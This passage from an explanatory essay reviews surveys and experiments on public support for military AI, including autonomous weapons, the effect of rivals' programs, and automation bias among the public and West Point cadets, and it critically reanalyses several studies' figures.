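Militaries also use AI for many tasks that involve no killing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) compared six uses, three lethal and three not, with different degrees of automation. Between late January and early March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 members of its online panels for the study, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated each use from 1 for "not at all appropriate" to 7 for "completely appropriate". The American averages were as follows.

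| Use of AI | Lethal force | Role of the AI | US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | No | Supports human decisions | 5.22 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | No | Makes proposals to a human | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | Acts autonomously | 4.99 |
| Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | Yes | Supports human decisions | 4.85 |
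| Suggesting attack options during combat | Yes | Makes proposals to a human | 4.83 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Yes | Acts autonomously | 4.31 |

The fully autonomous lethal system had the lowest support in every country. Among Americans, support fell by 0.23 points from the least to the most automated nonlethal use, and by 0.54 points from the least to the most automated lethal use. Nearly all of the second drop came when the human was removed from the decision. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because everyone rated the same six uses and these differ in more than lethality and automation. Still, the pattern suggests that people object mainly to the combination of killing and autonomy.

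Even so, the lowest average support was close to neutral. Only the British average for the autonomous lethal system, at 3.89, fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, which is 4 (the paper gives it as 3.5). The wording probably raised support. Respondents read about a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", which resembles the protective frame of 2016 and does not mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition would matter more if the question described an offensive weapon. More than a fifth of the Americans did not rate the autonomous lethal system.

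The same Americans averaged 6.05 out of 7 in agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. On average, they strongly endorsed this principle but mildly approved of a system that violates it. The averages don't show how many individuals did both, but they add to the doubts about reading ITIF's 79% as opposition to any particular weapon.

Jungherr and colleagues also examined who supports military AI. These findings are correlations from a single survey, so they cannot show what would change anyone's mind. The best predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, averaged over the six uses, compared with 0.17 points for hawkishness, or willingness to use military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy hardly predicted average support. In an analysis the researchers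 had not planned, it did predict lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Perhaps they want their own country to have it before an adversary does. Or some respondents may simply give high ratings to every survey item. That would fit another unexpected result, that people with more confidence in the international order were also more supportive.

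### Whether rivals' weapons raise support

There is more direct evidence that competition raises support. In August 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. 30% said yes, rising to 45% when they were asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing it. In a lecture that March, Horowitz had made the same claim about autonomous weapons, saying that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are developing and deploying them, as The Colgate Maroon-News reported. Gallup asked 3,128 adults a comparable question in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that support for US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% if other countries developed them first, while opposition fell from 48% to 32%. Strong support roughly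 doubled to 25%, according to Axios. Neither poll is reported to have compared randomly assigned groups, but DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, ran a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans and also found that support rose when people learned that rivals or allies were developing the weapons. They attribute this to concern for security. That is plausible for rivals, but news that allies are building a weapon may instead raise support by making it seem more acceptable. Competition from other countries did not reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

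## Trust in military AI: the studies with Lauren Kahn and others

Horowitz has studied both approval of autonomous weapons and reliance on machines, often with Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Someone can oppose autonomous weapons in a poll and still follow a targeting computer's recommendations. Researchers measure approval by asking people their views, and reliance by giving them a task, offering a machine's advice and recording whether they take it.

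People may approve of a technology they don't trust. Kreps, George and colleagues surveyed 1,008 Americans in October 2022 for *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (2023). They showed respondents hypothetical uses of AI, including armed drones, surgery and police surveillance, and asked separately whether they supported each use and whether they trusted it. Support sometimes exceeded trust, most clearly for police surveillance.

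Reliance on AI matters to the debate about a ban because software that only advises a commander falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A person still makes the decision, but this is a weak safeguard if they approve recommendations without checking them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that automation bias, or relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, can erode a user's control over an AI system. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is worth following.

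### Support for four uses of AI in 2018 and 2020

For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, shortly before chatbots made AI familiar to most people. They used the same national survey as Horowitz and Maxey. Respondents imagined that self-driving cars, robotic surgery, cyber defense and weapons could work with little or no human input. They then rated their support for each development from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), so the midpoint is 2.5.

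| Autonomous technology | Mean support, 2018 | Mean support, 2020 | Difference in support between low and high AI familiarity, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defense | 2.57 | 2.36 | 6% higher |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | 10% higher |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | 9% higher |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | No significant difference |

Autonomous weapons had the least support in both years. A companion article by the same four researchers, *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies* (2022), reports that 40.7% of respondents were somewhat or very supportive of them in 2018 and 31% in 2020. This drop of almost 10 points is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. But support for cyber defense fell by about as much, from 57.6% to 47.3%, so the cause was probably not specific to autonomous weapons.

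Respondents were more supportive of the weapons when the researchers asked how likely they would be to support using them in "a military mission of high importance to US national security". The 2020 average on that question was 2.31, still below the midpoint. This resembles the 2016 result, in which a stated benefit raised support, but it is weaker evidence because everyone answered both questions and the second differed from the first in several ways. It was about use rather than development, had different answer options, and described the mission as important.

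The researchers expected people who knew and used AI to be more favorable toward it. In the 2020 survey, they scored familiarity from 0 to 5, with one point each for using AI at home, using it at work, letting it choose music or films, and correctly answering each of two questions about machine learning. About 65% of respondents scored 0 or 1, and three people scored 5. Respondents with higher scores were more supportive of every technology except weapons. The researchers suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that people have no everyday experience of such weapons and get their ideas about them from films such as *The Terminator*.

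The index also combines two components that are related to support in opposite ways. People who used AI at home or at work were somewhat more supportive of autonomous weapons. This result is significant at the 5% level according to the article's text, but only at the looser 10% level in its regression results, so it is weak evidence. People who did better on the knowledge questions were less supportive, by 0.14 points for each point of knowledge, which is significant at the 5% level. Combining the two makes familiarity look irrelevant, when using AI and understanding it may go with different opinions. The knowledge questions were hard, though, and may not have measured understanding very well.

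This complicates a suggestion by Jungherr and colleagues that everyday encounters with AI shape opinion about its military uses. Their evidence concerns belief in AI's benefits rather than use of it, and in 2020 use was at most weakly associated with support for autonomous weapons. That may have changed since. In 2025, Gallup found that AI users were more optimistic than non-users about AI's effect on national security, though that question covers much more than weapons.

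Military service was not associated with stronger support for autonomous weapons either. About 11% of the sample had served, so this result is more informative than the 2013 headline figure, which came from a handful of active-duty respondents.

### The aircraft-identification experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023) examined behavior rather than opinions. Accidents involving the Patriot air-defense missile partly motivated the study. In 2003, failures in the missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' established practice of deferring to the automated settings made matters worse. Earlier experiments on automation bias had mostly used small American samples and rarely involved military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain,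 China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in China and Russia covered only urban adults. *International Studies Quarterly* published the results in 2024.

Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They started with five untimed practice rounds and learned immediately after each one whether they were right. In each of the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft, and the last five of these rounds were harder than the first five.

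After most answers, a "team member" recommended friend or enemy. This decision aid was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Participants read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that its testing and training were still under way. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied these descriptions and whether the recommendation was right. After seeing the recommendation, participants could keep their first answer or switch. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

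Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserves. The excessive trust among people who know a little would be an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. To test these predictions, they scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

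As expected, the estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25% as background increased, and fell to 16% for people with the most. People switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but if the aid was still in training, they were more willing to switch for an algorithm than for a human. Information about testing influenced people more if they already had above-average trust in AI. People who had got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

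### Whether switching shows bias

These percentages include both people who switched from a wrong answer because of correct advice and people who switched from a right answer because of incorrect advice. The curve therefore shows how often people with different backgrounds deferred to AI, but not how often they deferred too much.

The design allows a rough estimate of how often participants deferred to the AI. Its advice was right about half the time regardless of the participant's first answer, so it contradicted that answer in about half of the rounds. Someone who always followed it would have switched that often. If few people switched when the advice agreed with them, then even at the peak of the curve participants accepted only about half of the advice that contradicted them, and those with the most background accepted about a third.

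Whether accepting half is too much depends on how good the participants were and how good they had reason to think the aid was. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. For someone that unsure, following a system described as extensively tested is sensible. Its advice was actually no better than a coin toss, but nothing in the description suggested that. Participants relied on the advice more than its reliability warranted, but many made a reasonable choice given what they knew.

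The two ends of the curve are also hard to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn treat the 20% at the bottom as a sign of algorithm aversion and the 16% at the top as well-judged reliance, even though the people at the top took less advice. Accuracy data could justify treating them differently, and there is some in an appendix, where switches from a wrong answer to a right one count as accurate and switches from right to wrong count as inaccurate. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of these switches that were accurate rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

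People with more background in AI seem to have made better choices about when to switch answers, which supports Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation. But the calculation leaves out anyone who kept a wrong answer after receiving correct advice, which is how algorithm aversion would appear in this experiment. The right-hand end of the curve also depends on relatively few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9. Horowitz and Kahn randomized the advice, not people's backgrounds, so something else about people who know more about AI could explain the pattern.

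### West Point cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary people were suitable participants because matching the shapes of aircraft requires no military expertise. Soldiers might still treat the advice differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The question had become more pressing by the time the results appeared, because the United States had reportedly used an AI decision aid, the Maven Smart System, extensively to speed up targeting in its war against Iran.

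The researchers thought that officers who must decide quickly might rely on a machine that is supposed to be accurate, or that training might teach them when to doubt it. A course director invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of extra credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country data who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

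They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Comparable public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background, on an index from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |
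| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The study's headline figures for automation bias are 9.0% and 3.9%. Their denominators, 1,592 and 516, match the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right and this error was impossible. Counting those rounds makes the error look about half as common as it was. The adjusted rates of 18.2% and 8.3% use only the rounds with wrong advice and better describe the risk. On either measure, cadets made the error less than half as often.

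The gap is probably real, although the 3.9% represents only 20 mistakes. The estimates adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, sex and age have 95% intervals that don't overlap (15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets). The raw comparison may even understate the difference. The cadets were better at the task, so they probably started with the right answer more often and had more chances to be misled by wrong advice.

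Algorithm aversion can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after, by Kahn and colleagues' account, rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. The researchers expected cadets to reject correct advice less often than the public, but found almost no difference, 44.4% against 45.1%. They concluded that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

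That conclusion is shaky because of how the researchers counted rejection. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so rejecting right advice in 45% of all rounds means rejecting it around nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes everyone who didn't switch, even people whose first answer was already right. Cadets were probably right more often to begin with, so the nearly equal figures could hide a lower rate of real rejection among them. The finding that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice may also simply reflect how often people were right the first time. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

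The reason the cadets were less prone to automation bias is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The academy selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited to the study took part. All the cadets attended a US institution, while the public sample came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The adjustment accounts for sex, but not for nationality or the qualities that lead people to apply to a military academy and get in.

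Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people direct experience of AI making confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that the average person's understanding of AI probably hadn't changed much either. But they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores "undoubtedly" reflect greater exposure since 2022. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public sample agreed. A skeptical group will follow less advice of every kind, and these data can't show whether the skepticism came from West Point or from three more years of using AI.

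One result counts against AI education as the explanation. In rounds with wrong advice, a participant's AI background did not predict whether they followed that advice. The analysis covered only 870 rounds and looked for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed the curve found in the earlier experiment. Still, if knowing about AI protected the cadets, some sign of that should appear in these rounds. A better test would give randomly chosen cadets extra AI training and see whether they made fewer errors than the rest.

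Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the aid was described as extensively tested, whereas the comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested aids. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of good calibration. It is a sensible habit for a future officer, but it brought no benefit in the experiment because the "extensively tested" aids were wrong just as often as the untested ones.

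Clicking "friend" or "enemy" on a survey is also very different from approving a strike, where mistakes kill people and a commander may be waiting for an answer. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to those conditions by using a detailed replica of a military AI targeting system.

### Autonomy, trust and blame

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, studied public trust in the weapons themselves. In three survey experiments with a representative American sample, they varied how much control a human or a machine had. They measured support for using military force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

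Whether a human or a machine was in control had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, however, Americans expected an autonomous drone to misidentify targets more often than a remote-controlled one. These findings seem at odds, but the two questions differ, because someone can believe that a machine works as designed and still doubt that it can distinguish civilians from combatants.

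Interpersonal trust, the kind people normally place in each other, did fall as the machine became more autonomous. If people trust the machine less without thinking it less reliable, better engineering alone may not persuade them. That would fit the moral objections people gave Carpenter, though trusting a machine less is not the same as objecting to it on moral grounds.

People also blamed the operator less as autonomy increased, which fits the critics' worry about who would answer for a machine's mistakes. Blaming the operator less is fair if the operator didn't choose the target. People may have shifted the blame to the commander who ordered the mission, the manufacturer or the government. If the blame instead disappeared, a military would face less public anger when a machine killed civilians by mistake than when a pilot did, and so less pressure to prevent the next mistake.
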